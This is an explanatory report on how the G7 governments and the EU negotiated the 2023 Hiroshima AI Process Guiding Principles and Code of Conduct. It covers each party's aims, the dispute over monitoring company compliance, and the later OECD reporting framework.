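# How the G7 governments negotiated the 2023 Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct

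## What were the G7 governments negotiating in 2023, and how did the talks proceed?

The Hiroshima AI Process is a series of talks on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) among the European Union (EU) and the Group of Seven (G7) governments: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. G7 leaders launched the talks at their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. On 30 October 2023 they issued the two main results, which were eleven Guiding Principles for organisations that develop advanced AI systems and a longer Code of Conduct that turns each principle into recommended actions. Both texts are voluntary. During the negotiations, the EU was also finishing the AI Act, a binding law on the same technology, and this limited what the EU could agree to.

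### The G7 and the EU's place in it

The G7 has no founding treaty and no permanent staff. Each year one member holds the presidency, hosts the meetings and steers the work. Japan held the presidency in 2023 and Italy in 2024. Members proceed by consensus, and their joint statements are political agreements that no court can enforce. Lawyers call guidance of this kind "soft law". Following it may help a company manage its risks, but nothing guarantees that companies will comply, as Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) point out in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*.

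The EU takes part in the G7 alongside the seven member countries. Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe it as a "non-enumerated" member, whose two presidents (of the European Council and of the European Commission, the EU's executive) both attend the leaders' summits. *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, likewise lists the EU beside the seven countries and puts the international organisations in a separate group of invitees. Three EU member states, France, Germany and Italy, are also G7 members in their own right. They speak for themselves, and the EU's representatives speak for the Union, so a "European position" in the talks could mean more than one thing.

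### The sequence of the talks

The G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, on 29 and 30 April 2023. Three Japanese ministers shared the chair: Kono Taro (digital transformation), Matsumoto Takeaki (internal affairs and communications) and Nishimura Yasutoshi (economy, trade and industry). In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), the ministers planned further talks on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). They also recorded that approaches and policy instruments "may vary across G7 members", so the members had accepted differences over legislation before they had a common text to negotiate. Leaders repeated the quoted phrase in May, and ministers used it again in December.

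On 20 May, the G7 leaders issued a communiqué, which Japan's Cabinet Office reprinted in *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023). It told ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process "through a G7 working group", in cooperation with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which runs practical projects. The leaders asked for "discussions on generative AI by the end of this year", on topics that could include governance, copyright, transparency and disinformation. They did not ask for a code of conduct, which first appeared as an aim in the official texts in September.

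Officials did most of the negotiating. They were due to hold their first working-level meeting on 30 May, as Komiya (2023) reported for Reuters in *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week*. Yoichi Iida, an official at Japan's communications ministry, chaired the working group. According to his speaker's biography at the conference Asia Tech x Singapore, he led the discussion to agreement on both texts. In July and August, the OECD secretariat drafted a report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, using input from G7 members. It is less clear who drafted the principles and the Code, since none of the official texts names an author. Japan is the most likely author, but this is an inference from the G7 custom that the presidency usually prepares the drafts.

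Japan's timetable was public by August. According to Access Partnership's *Access Alert* (2023), a consultancy's note on the plan, observers expected a draft code in an interim report in September, outside consultation on 9 October, and a final report to leaders in November or December. The September meeting produced less than that. Matsumoto chaired a one-hour online meeting of ministers on 7 September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要* (2023). Eight parties could hardly have written a text in an hour, so the working group had presumably settled nearly all of it beforehand.

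In their statement of 7 September 2023, G7 ministers committed to developing a code of conduct and listed ten possible principles as its basis, but they did not include a draft. They left each jurisdiction free to apply the principles through "legal frameworks", "voluntary commitments", other instruments or a combination. The next day, according to Cabinet Office minutes, Matsumoto told a government council in Tokyo that it was a significant result that ministers had managed to list items in some detail.

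The talks then moved to Kyoto, where Japan was hosting the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum. At the forum's opening, Japan's prime minister announced that draft principles and a code would go to G7 leaders for approval, Digital Watch reported. At an informal meeting there on 9 October, the G7 agreed a draft of the principles for public comment, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' slides, *広島ＡＩプロセスについて* (2023). The list had grown from ten principles to eleven. On its page for the *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, the European Commission described the text as one that ministers had agreed "for stakeholder consultation", a weaker commitment than agreeing on its content.

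From 13 to 20 October the Commission ran a survey on the draft principles. It planned to use the answers to inform the EU's position in the remaining talks, as Moody's reported in *EC launches survey on G7 principles on generative AI* (2023). The Commission also meant the answers to feed into the longer Code, but respondents did not have its text. Both documents were final ten days after the survey closed.

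On 30 October, the G7 leaders welcomed the two texts in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) and called on organisations to commit to applying the Code. They also told ministers to finish a wider policy framework by the end of the year. They issued the statement just before the November-to-December window that Japan had planned for its final report, and two days before the United Kingdom opened its AI Safety Summit, which the statement also mentions.

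Ministers adopted that framework online on 1 December. Suzuki Junji, by then Japan's minister for internal affairs and communications, chaired the AI part of the meeting, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers’ Meeting* (2023). The framework has four parts: the OECD's report, the principles, the Code and a set of joint projects. In their G7 statement of 1 December 2023, the ministers extended the eleven principles to "all AI actors", including those who only deploy or use the systems, and added a twelfth on digital literacy and responsible use. They did not change the October wording for developers. Leaders endorsed the package on 6 December.

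### The two texts of 30 October

The Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct have the same skeleton. Each has eleven numbered headings, and the headings match almost word for word. In condensed form, the Code's eleven actions are:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, including before release.
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after release.
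3. Publish each system's capabilities, limits, and appropriate and inappropriate uses.
4. Share information and report incidents among companies, governments, civil society and academia.
5. Adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management, including privacy.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders.
7. Where technically feasible, use watermarks or similar means to identify AI-generated content.
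8. Give priority to research on societal, safety and security risks.
9. Give priority to systems that address problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them.
11. Manage the quality of input data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The two documents differ in the text under their headings. Under the first heading, the G7's Guiding Principles have a short paragraph saying that developers should test their systems internally and through independent outsiders, act on what they find, and keep datasets and decisions traceable. One method it names is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, the text under the same heading runs to more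 than a page. It says developers should document the tests, run them in secure environments and repeat them at several checkpoints, particularly before release. It then lists seven kinds of risk, ranging from help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, through offensive hacking and harmful bias, to models that copy themselves and chain reactions that could affect "an entire city".

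The Code adds detail under other headings too. Under the third, both texts call for transparency reports on all significant new releases, but only the Code sets out what a report should contain, such as the results of red-teaming. Under the sixth, the Code adds that developers should keep model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) in a secure environment with limited access. The Code is weaker on training data. Under the eleventh principle, the G7 wanted support for "appropriate transparency of training datasets", but the Code lists transparency as one example of a measure that developers "could" take.

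The Code is long, but its obligations are loose. Its wording varies between "should", "are encouraged to" and "commit to", and phrases such as "as appropriate" qualify many of the actions. It has no deadlines, no penalties and no technical threshold for deciding which systems it covers. It applies to "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Habuka and Socol de la Osa think the governments probably chose such a flexible definition to keep up with the technology. The governments also promised to develop proposals for monitoring tools, a point on which they had disagreed.

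The firmest language in both documents comes before the numbered actions. Organisations "should not develop or deploy" systems in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. The G7 still left the definition of a substantial risk to each developer or each country's law.

### The AI Act in October 2023

The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. To become law it needed the agreement of the European Parliament and of the Council, where the governments of the member states sit. By the autumn of 2023 the three institutions were in the closing rounds of talks, known as trilogues. *Artificial intelligence* (2023), an update the law firm Osborne Clarke published the day after the G7 texts came out, describes their progress. At the round of 2 and 3 October, negotiators agreed on requirements for high-risk systems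 and on fines, and had "started to converge" on foundation models. At the next round, on 24 October, they left most of the agenda open. Six days before the G7 leaders' statement, they still had not settled how to regulate foundation models and generative AI, the systems the G7 texts covered.

The negotiators were also short of time. Spain, which held the Council's presidency, wanted a deal by the end of the year. If they missed that deadline, they had until mid-February 2024 to prepare a text for the Parliament's last session before the June elections.

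All this left the Commission little room in the G7. It could not promise its partners any particular treatment of foundation models, because Parliament and Council had yet to decide on one. It also had reason to avoid a G7 text implying that voluntary promises were enough, since opponents of strict rules could have quoted it in Brussels. That second point is an inference from the Commission's situation, and no official said so publicly. According to Moody's, the Commission told respondents to its October survey that the principles "have no impact" on the proposed Act or on the negotiations over it. This was plainly right legally, because a G7 statement cannot amend a bill, but politically it reads more like a reassurance and would be hard to test.

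The solution was to present the Code as a complement to the AI Act. In the survey form, a copy of which EY hosts, the Commission wrote that the global commitments "would complement" the legally binding rules of the "more comprehensive" Act. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), published on the day of the leaders' statement, used nearly the same wording. The G7 Code allows this reading. Under it, jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches", and companies should follow the actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". An EU official could read that as describing the AI Act, and an official from a government with no such law in preparation could sign the Code without promising one. The EU published the finished Act in July 2024, with provisions on general-purpose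 AI.

### The evidence on the talks

The working group met in private, so any account of the bargaining has to combine sources of uneven quality. The most reliable are the official texts, which record what all the parties could accept on a given date. A reader can follow a clause through successive versions, from September to October to the final text. A new phrase is evidence that somebody wanted it and nobody blocked it, but seldom of who wanted it. A match with one government's domestic policy is weak evidence at best, since several governments were drawing on the same ideas.

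Public statements by named officials are good evidence of what a government wanted others to believe about its aims, but weaker evidence of what happened in the negotiations. When Commission President Ursula von der Leyen welcomed the two texts in the European Commission release as "reflecting EU values", she was also defending the EU's record. Iida's public account has a similar limit. He discussed the process in April 2024 at an event that the Japanese government helped to fund, *In Conversation with Yoichi Iida* (2024), hosted by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

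Press reports are often the only source on disagreements between the governments, and their value depends on the reporter's evidence. Table.Media's *G7 ministers agree on guidelines for generative AI* (12 October 2023) mentions that the news outlet Contexte already had the draft principles, which Japan had not yet officially published. A leaked document is strong evidence because readers could soon compare it with the public version. An unnamed official's account of which delegation objected to what is much harder to check, and the official may have had a motive for giving it. Two reports that agree deserve more weight than one, provided they don't rely on the same person.

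Later scholarship is mostly useful for judging how well the Code fits each country's law. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, for example, compare the Code with the G7 members' AI rules and find a high degree of compatibility. This is poor evidence about what governments conceded in the talks, because a single government may have pushed through a text that suits everyone, or the text may require very little of anyone.

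## What did each government want from the code?

The G7 governments agreed on the dangers of generative AI sooner than on what to do about them. In May 2023, leaders asked for an early stocktaking of opportunities and challenges, so the OECD surveyed the members and published the answers in *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Ministers drew on that report in their statement of 7 September 2023, which named fairness, security and safety among the members' main concerns. The opportunities they listed were just as general: productivity, innovation, healthcare and help with the climate crisis. The OECD credits the survey with helping to structure the talks, but cautions that the answers are a "snapshot in time" from the first half of 2023. Most of the bargaining came later. Governments that shared a concern about safety could also support almost any policy, from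 legislation to voluntary commitments by companies.

The governments differed on how to regulate AI. CSIS's *The Path to Trustworthy AI* contrasts the EU and Canada, which were promoting comprehensive and binding rules, with Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. This division is based on domestic policy and only partly explains the talks, because the working group was writing a voluntary text. A government could want such a text as a stopgap before legislation, as a substitute for it, or as a way to spread rules it already had.

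### The European Union

The EU wanted a voluntary code before the G7 had decided to write one. On 31 May 2023, eleven days after the Hiroshima communiqué, Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, announced one in Luleå, Sweden, at a meeting of the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating policy. Her reason was that the AI Act would take two to three years to apply "in the best possible case", while the technology was developing "by the month", according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2023). She promised a draft within weeks and a final version for companies to sign "very, very soon".

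Vestager gave few details of the code's content, but in a tweet after the press conference she mentioned watermarking and external audits as ideas that could feature in it, according to The Star's *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023). The mention of audits suggests that the Commission was already thinking about verification, which it reportedly pressed for in the autumn, although an external audit is not the same as a check on whether companies keep to a code.

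The American side was less definite. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, said the Council had an important role in helping to establish "voluntary codes of conduct", in the plural, open to all like-minded countries. The two sides did not mention a code in the AI section of their joint statement (White House, 2023). They agreed to give more attention to generative AI in an existing programme on standards and risk management, and added that this work would "complement the G7 Hiroshima AI process". The EU–US code therefore depended on what Vestager, and to a much lesser extent Blinken, told reporters.

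The code became a G7 text partly because Vestager had wanted the G7 involved from the start. The law firm Covington, in *EU and US lawmakers agree to draft AI code of conduct* (2023), understood that the finished code would go to G7 leaders as a joint transatlantic proposal. Science|Business' *EU and US hatch transatlantic plan to rein in ChatGPT* (2023) reported that Vestager hoped for an agreement among the G7 countries and invited partners such as India and Indonesia, a group with about a third of the world's population. In July the US government announced commitments it had negotiated with American companies, and in September the G7 ministers took up the idea of a code.

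It is unclear when officials dropped the separate EU–US draft, or whether they ever completed it. In its release of 30 October, the European Commission described one continuous effort, saying it had worked with G7 partners since "first announcing its intention" in Luleå. That is probably right about the Commission's own intentions, but it leaves out the change of partners and starting text. Judging from the sequence of events, the G7 process probably absorbed the plan, because from July the US government had its own text to promote and so less reason to write another with Brussels.

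The EU's stated purpose stayed the same throughout. In Kyoto in October, Commission vice-president Věra Jourová said the code would be a strong basis for safety and a bridge until regulation was in place, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. Two named officials gave the same account more than four months apart, so this is one of the better-documented aims in the talks.

The EU also wanted a text that fitted the AI Act. The Commission had assured respondents to its October survey that the principles would not affect the bill. But CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* reports that members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act later told CSIS that the G7 Code had directly inspired some of its sections, such as the article on transparency obligations. Both accounts can be true, since the Code could influence legislators without binding them.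 The members' account suggests that the Commission had good reason to care about the Code's wording, beyond avoiding a conflict with the bill.

### The United States

On 21 July 2023, President Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight promises, which the administration grouped under safety, security and trust in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies would:

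- test their systems before release, partly through independent experts
- share information about risks with each other, governments and researchers
- protect the weights of unreleased models
- help outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities
- develop watermarks or similar ways to mark AI-generated content
- publish their systems' capabilities, limits and appropriate uses
- give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy
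- build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies joined the White House commitments in September. The two rounds differed in scope, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The July commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, so they did not apply to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. For the September group, the threshold was each company's own most advanced model, which brought in firms that were behind the leaders.

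The promises were also vague. The text gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so Wang and colleagues had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators to score companies on them. Using public evidence up to the end of 2024, they found that 16 companies, including Apple, which joined in 2024, met 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. A company that kept a promise without publishing anything about it would get no credit for it, so the figures measure disclosure as well as conduct. They still give an idea of the model the US government was offering its partners, which was a set of sensible, loosely worded practices that companies had already accepted.

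The administration preferred voluntary promises largely because only Congress could pass a general AI law, and it had not done so. Jillian Deutsch and Alberto Nardelli of Bloomberg report in *G-7 plans to ask AI companies to agree to watermarks, audits* (2023) that the administration had called for regulation but was limited in what it could do alone. Promises needed no vote and could start at once. Another advantage of voluntary measures, according to Wang and colleagues, is that they can harmonise practice between countries with different legal systems. A G7 code built on the July commitments would have extended them to foreign companies, while adding little to what American companies had already promised. No official put it in quite those terms, but this was probably why the administration pursued the code.

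In its July fact sheet, the White House reported having consulted 20 governments on the commitments, including all six of the other G7 countries. The list includes France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, but not the EU's institutions. The administration also wanted the commitments to "support and complement" Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima Process, which is a polite way of proposing them as a contribution.

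Deutsch and Nardelli made a stronger claim in early October, writing that the United States "has been pushing for" the other G7 countries to adopt the commitments. They do not attribute this claim to anyone, although the same article cites people familiar with the matter on the dispute over monitoring, in which the United States reportedly opposed any oversight. The claim of pressure therefore depends on the reporters' own knowledge, and they do not describe what form the pressure took. The fact sheet makes it credible that the US government wanted its commitments adopted, but how hard it pushed is less certain.

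The commitments were formally temporary, like the code that Vestager had proposed. The companies said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force, and the administration promised to pursue bipartisan legislation. In Luleå, Blinken had also spoken of a gap between the arrival of a technology and governments working out how to regulate it. The two governments could therefore describe a voluntary code in nearly the same words. But the EU had a bill in its final negotiations, while the US administration had only a plan to seek one, which made its interim arrangement hard to distinguish in practice from a permanent one.

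The Biden administration was willing to impose duties on AI companies at home where it had the legal power, even as it reportedly resisted a G7 mechanism for checking on them. On 30 October, the day the G7 published its two texts, Biden signed an executive order on AI (Digital Watch, *DW Weekly #134*, 2023). The order required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the federal government. American officials later told CSIS that the G7 work had helped with their own rule-making.

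Donald Trump repealed the order on the first day of his second term, as CSIS recounts in *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, but the companies' commitments formally remained in place.

### Japan

Japan chaired the negotiations and also had its own preference. The best-known report on that preference, iTnews Asia's *Japan leaning toward softer AI rules than EU*, dates from early July 2023. It cited an unnamed official close to the government's deliberations, who said that Japan was leaning towards softer rules than the EU's and that its approach would probably be closer to the American one. The motive was economic, as Japan hoped that AI would raise growth, ease a labour shortage and create demand for the advanced chips it planned to manufacture. The official did not explain where Japan's rules would differ from the EU's.

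This report is about Japan's domestic rules, and the official made no claim about the G7 text. But a softer approach in Japan mattered to the talks because it could weaken the EU's effort to make its own rules a global benchmark. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, was in Tokyo that week to promote the EU's rules.

Matsuo Yutaka, the University of Tokyo professor who chaired Japan's AI Strategy Council, called the EU's rules a "little too strict". He thought one proposed duty, to disclose the copyrighted material used to train a model, was "almost impossible" to meet. Matsuo was an adviser, not a minister, and he also sat on the board of SoftBank, a large technology investor. But his view matched the government's 2023 policy, which put voluntary efforts by businesses first, as CSIS describes in *Norms in New Technological Domains*. In June the council told two ministries to merge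 their existing AI guidelines and update them for generative AI. The new guidelines came out in April 2024 and were in line with the G7 Code. A voluntary international code suited Japan well because it was preparing something similar for its own companies.

As chair, Japan also needed a text that every other member would sign. Kishida Fumio, the prime minister, told the Kyoto forum that the task was to "strike a balance between promotion and regulation", according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023* (2023), a transcript of the session. In the same speech he announced public support for AI development, including computing capacity and foundation models. He wanted the rules to reach beyond the G7 so that countries of the Global South could benefit from trustworthy AI.

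The Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024), published after the talks, is the most candid Japanese account. It explains that the negotiators used "a certain level of abstraction" so that parties with different perspectives could agree. Matsuo, whom the government quotes there, considered it a great achievement to have still included some specific points. He placed Japan "in the middle ground" between promoters of AI and those who lean towards regulation. The article is publicity for a diplomatic success, so its praise is weak evidence. The remark about abstraction is more useful, since a government has no obvious reason to volunteer that its text is vague unless it thinks agreement required vagueness.

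By October, European officials were describing Japan as a partner. Jourová told Reuters in Kyoto that she saw "a lot of convergence" in how the EU and Japan looked at generative AI, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *EU and Japan see converging thinking on generative AI, official says* (2023). She was comparing Japan with China, which she had recently visited and where, she said, it was "a totally different thing". With the Japanese, there was no need to explain "basic, basic things". This is a low bar for convergence, since two governments can share basic values and still disagree about whether to legislate. In the same article, Reuters continued to contrast the EU's law with Japan's more flexible guidelines. Jourová also said the code needed further work.

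European Commission Vice-President Jourová and Suzuki Junji, Japan's communications minister, also launched the consultation together, according to EU Reporter's *Vice-President Jourová in Japan to attend the 18th Internet Governance Forum* (2023). This is consistent with Japan, as chair, wanting the EU publicly committed to the process and the Commission wanting credit for it.

Japan preferred light rules in 2023 but did not rule out legislation. CSIS reports that the ruling party and the Cabinet Office's AI strategy team both recommended new regulation of large foundation models in the first half of 2024, but that a government study group returned to favoring existing laws and voluntary measures in February 2025.

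### The United Kingdom and Canada

The British government's domestic policy, set out in a March 2023 white paper, left AI to existing regulators and proposed no general AI law. British officials thought they could find a middle way, less "draconian" than the EU's approach and less "blasé" than that of American lawmakers, according to a Financial Times report cited in Information Age's *EU/US global AI code of conduct ‘within weeks’*. Observers tended to see the UK's approach as closer to the American one.

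The UK's main diplomatic project that autumn was its own AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) noted that representatives of all the G7 members and of the AI industry were due to attend. China, which was not part of the G7 talks, signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration along with the United States. The declaration was an agreement among governments, whereas the G7 Code was addressed to companies. The other G7 members treated the two projects as compatible. In July the US administration had said that its commitments should support both, and Kishida told the summit online that Japan wanted to work closely with it.

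Canada was preparing a binding law and using a voluntary code in the meantime, the same combination that the Commission wanted internationally. According to CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*, the Canadian government had proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022, with compliance requirements for high-impact uses of AI. In September 2023, while that bill was still pending, the government issued a voluntary code for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI systems.

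Domestic policy is a poor basis for concluding that Canada sided with the EU in the working group or that the UK sided with the United States. Canada's bill suggests alignment with the EU, but its voluntary code could equally suggest alignment with the United States. The UK had a summit to protect as well as a regulatory philosophy. Either government could have taken a different position on any particular clause.

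### France, Germany and Italy

The three EU countries in the G7 did not all share the Commission's view of what a voluntary code was for. In November 2023, about three weeks after the G7 texts came out, France, Germany and Italy agreed on a joint position on foundation models in the AI Act. They supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag*. Under their proposal, developers would have to publish information about their safety tests but would face no penalties at first for withholding it, though the three governments left open the possibility of sanctions later. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology.

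The Commission saw a code as an interim step toward binding rules, but France, Germany and Italy proposed that codes largely replace such rules for foundation models. GZERO Media attributes their proposal to a desire to help European AI companies. Technology companies including Apple, Google and SAP signed a letter supporting it, while one member of the European Parliament called it "a declaration of war". The three countries' position mattered because, as Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, pointed out, together they could form a blocking minority if EU governments voted on the AI Act.

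None of this proves that the three governments argued for weaker wording in the G7 talks, which had ended by then. Their position may have hardened in November as the deadline for the Act approached. Germany, at least, was discussing AI with the United States on its own behalf in the final days of the talks, while the Commission spoke for the Union. Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023) reports, citing government circles, that the G7 reached agreement on the Code while Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, was visiting Washington and New York to coordinate on AI. The report does not credit Wissing with the agreement, and the timing may be a coincidence.

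## Should anyone check whether companies comply?

By early October 2023, the G7 governments had a draft of eleven principles but disagreed about whether anyone should monitor the companies that adopted them. Deutsch and Nardelli reported the dispute for Bloomberg on 6 October, three days before the governments agreed on the draft for public comment. According to their sources, the United States opposed any oversight, while the EU wanted a mechanism to check compliance and publicly name companies that broke the code.

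This is the best-documented disagreement in the talks, but the only direct evidence for it is one article. Deutsch and Nardelli attribute both positions to "people familiar with the matter", who asked for anonymity because the negotiations were private. The reporters spoke to more than one person and had seen a copy of the draft, so they probably had good access. They do not say whether their sources were officials or which government they worked for, so "opposed to any oversight" could be the American delegation's own position or an opponent's unfriendly summary of it. They also do not give reasons for either position, or say where Canada, Japan and the UK stood or whether France, Germany and Italy supported the EU's demand.

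Some independent evidence supports the reported European position. Vestager had suggested external audits in May, and a week after the article appeared, the Commission publicly asked what form monitoring should take. The evidence for the reported American position is weaker. The vagueness of the White House commitments is consistent with it, but no named US official seems to have argued publicly against monitoring the G7 code.

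### The arguments for and against checking

Since neither side's reasons are on record, the arguments below come from outside the negotiations or follow from the situation the governments were in.

The main argument for checking is that a company can endorse a voluntary code, take the credit and change nothing. EY (2023), an accounting and consulting firm, told the Commission that effective monitoring was "integral to the credibility" of the principles. It wanted independent experts to verify companies' own assessments in some high-risk cases. EY sells assurance services, so it had a commercial interest in recommending this, but campaigners with no such interest also wanted monitoring. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties worried that people harmed by an AI system could not use the principles to complain to a regulator or go to court (Shrishak, 2023, *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI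 consultation*). Monitoring would not give them that right, but it might at least produce public evidence of what a company had failed to do, and public naming would give companies a reason to follow the code.

The first argument against publicly naming violators is that companies could decline to join. Signing would expose a company to public censure that it could avoid by staying out. Naming could therefore discourage the companies with the weakest practices, which a code most needs to reach. Later experience gives this argument some support. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews that University of Tokyo researchers held with 11 organisations taking part in the G7's eventual reporting scheme. The researchers' proposal to rank or score the reports met objections. These objections do not show that companies would refuse to take part, but a list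 of violators would be harsher than a ranking.

Another difficulty was the wording of the code. Phrases such as "as appropriate" leave open what counts as a breach, so before naming a company for breaking the code, a monitoring body would have to decide how much testing is enough, or which incidents a company must share. Its decisions could then work like regulation that no legislature had passed. That would have been awkward for the Biden administration to accept, since the United States had no general AI law. The administration's executive order of 30 October showed that it supported some oversight. If Bloomberg's sources were right, it probably objected to international oversight, or to oversight of a code it regarded as voluntary.

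A body could also check companies without naming them, by reviewing them in confidence and publishing only general findings. This would avoid much of the deterrent effect. Companies are often reluctant to share information about vulnerabilities widely, so EY similarly proposed that they share it within peer groups or confidentially with a trusted expert body. The EU reportedly asked for both checking and naming, the combination most likely to put companies off.

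### The compromise paragraph

The governments postponed settling the dispute. In the October draft, which the European Commission published, they "commit to develop proposals" for monitoring tools and mechanisms, in consultation with the OECD, GPAI and others. In the next sentence they encourage organisations to help develop effective monitoring mechanisms, "which we may explore to develop".

The governments promised only to propose monitoring mechanisms, which they said they "may explore to develop". They set no deadline and did not mention breaches, verification or naming companies that failed to comply. The mechanisms were meant to "help organizations stay accountable", but the governments did not specify to whom. They also asked organisations to contribute best practices, which gave companies a part in designing their own monitoring. An EU official could point to a commitment and to the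 word "monitoring", while an American official could point out that no mechanism had to exist. This is an inference from the wording, but it is hard to see why anyone would write "may explore to develop" except to satisfy a party that did not want to promise more.

It is unclear when the negotiators wrote this paragraph. Deutsch and Nardelli had seen a copy of the draft and list many of its provisions, but they do not mention this paragraph. The negotiators may have added it in the last three days before the Kyoto meeting, or it may already have been in the draft while the governments were still arguing about what it should lead to.

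The same two sentences appear word for word in the final Code of Conduct. After them, the G7 added a sentence encouraging organisations to set up internal governance structures, "including self-assessment mechanisms", so that they implement the actions responsibly. The October draft has no equivalent, but the comparison needs some caution because the Code is more detailed throughout. Self-assessment is the only way of checking compliance that the Code recommends outright, and the one that a government opposed to oversight is least likely to object to.

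### The Commission's survey

Between the two versions, the Commission had used its one-week survey to ask about monitoring. The form reminded respondents that G7 members had committed to develop proposals, and asked what the monitoring mechanism should look like. Respondents could choose more than one of four options:

- monitoring by an internationally trusted organisation
- monitoring by national organisations
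- self-assessment
- no monitoring.

Respondents then had 1,000 characters to explain their choice. Despite the last option, the question was worded as if there would be a mechanism, which suited the EU's reported position. But none of the options mentioned publicly naming companies, so the survey could show whom respondents trusted to do the monitoring but not whether they supported this more contentious half of the EU's demand.

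The European Commission does not appear to have published a breakdown of the survey answers. In its statement of 30 October, it described the principles as "informed by the results of a stakeholder survey", but the results did not change the monitoring paragraph. The few answers that respondents published themselves don't show what respondents overall thought, though two of them are surprisingly similar. EY thought that national authorities were best equipped to monitor companies, and that an international body could coordinate them. Shrishak also wanted national and international monitoring, with coordination between the two, and regular transparency reports from the monitoring bodies.

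### From monitoring to reporting

The G7 returned to the postponed question in 2024, under Italy's presidency. At Trento on 15 March, digital ministers agreed to "identify, develop, and introduce" tools for monitoring how organisations apply the Code. The mandate is in *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, an annex to their declaration. It was firmer than the 2023 text because ministers now planned to introduce monitoring tools. It was also narrower because it covered only organisations that commit to the Code voluntarily, so a company could still avoid monitoring by not signing up.

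The G7 then asked the OECD to do the work, and the OECD designed a questionnaire. Seventeen organisations sat on the task force that advised on it, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The companies therefore helped write the questions they would later answer. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft between July and September 2024. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) lists the next steps as shortening the text, avoiding duplication of other frameworks, building an online form and proposing a brand for participants, with no step for verification.

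The OECD launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, covering the Code's eleven actions. Organisations had to explain, for example, how they identify and test for risks, protect their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers in full.

By 23 April 2025, 19 organisations had submitted reports, among them Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Six more, including Amazon, followed by the end of the year. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the organisations on the task force that helped to design the framework had reported. Meta was one of those that did not report in 2025.

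### What the OECD checks

The OECD checks that an organisation is based in an eligible country and has answered every question, and that its links and other supporting materials are accessible. Under the framework's rules, the OECD "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". Organisations attest that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge. Those that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire appear under a "HAIP Brand" on the OECD's website, but the OECD states that being listed does not mean it endorses their practices or certifies that they comply.

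The rules contain one provision that resembles what the EU wanted. The OECD may remove an organisation from the brand page if it turns out to have acted in a way that is "not in line with its submission", or to have knowingly given inaccurate information. This is a weak sanction. The OECD does not investigate the answers, so it would depend on a journalist, a rival or a former employee to expose the problem. It would also judge a company's actions against the company's own report, so a company that openly described poor practices would pass. And the rules do not require the OECD to announce or explain a removal.

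Bogen and colleagues examined whether outsiders could use the published reports to check compliance themselves. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed people who work on AI (110 replied) and interviewed some of those involved. They concluded that most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify". Many questions asked whether an organisation did something, but not how. Companies described their red-teaming but rarely gave results such as error rates, and most did not separate what they already did from what they planned. Reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and some developers of large models mostly linked to documents they had published elsewhere.

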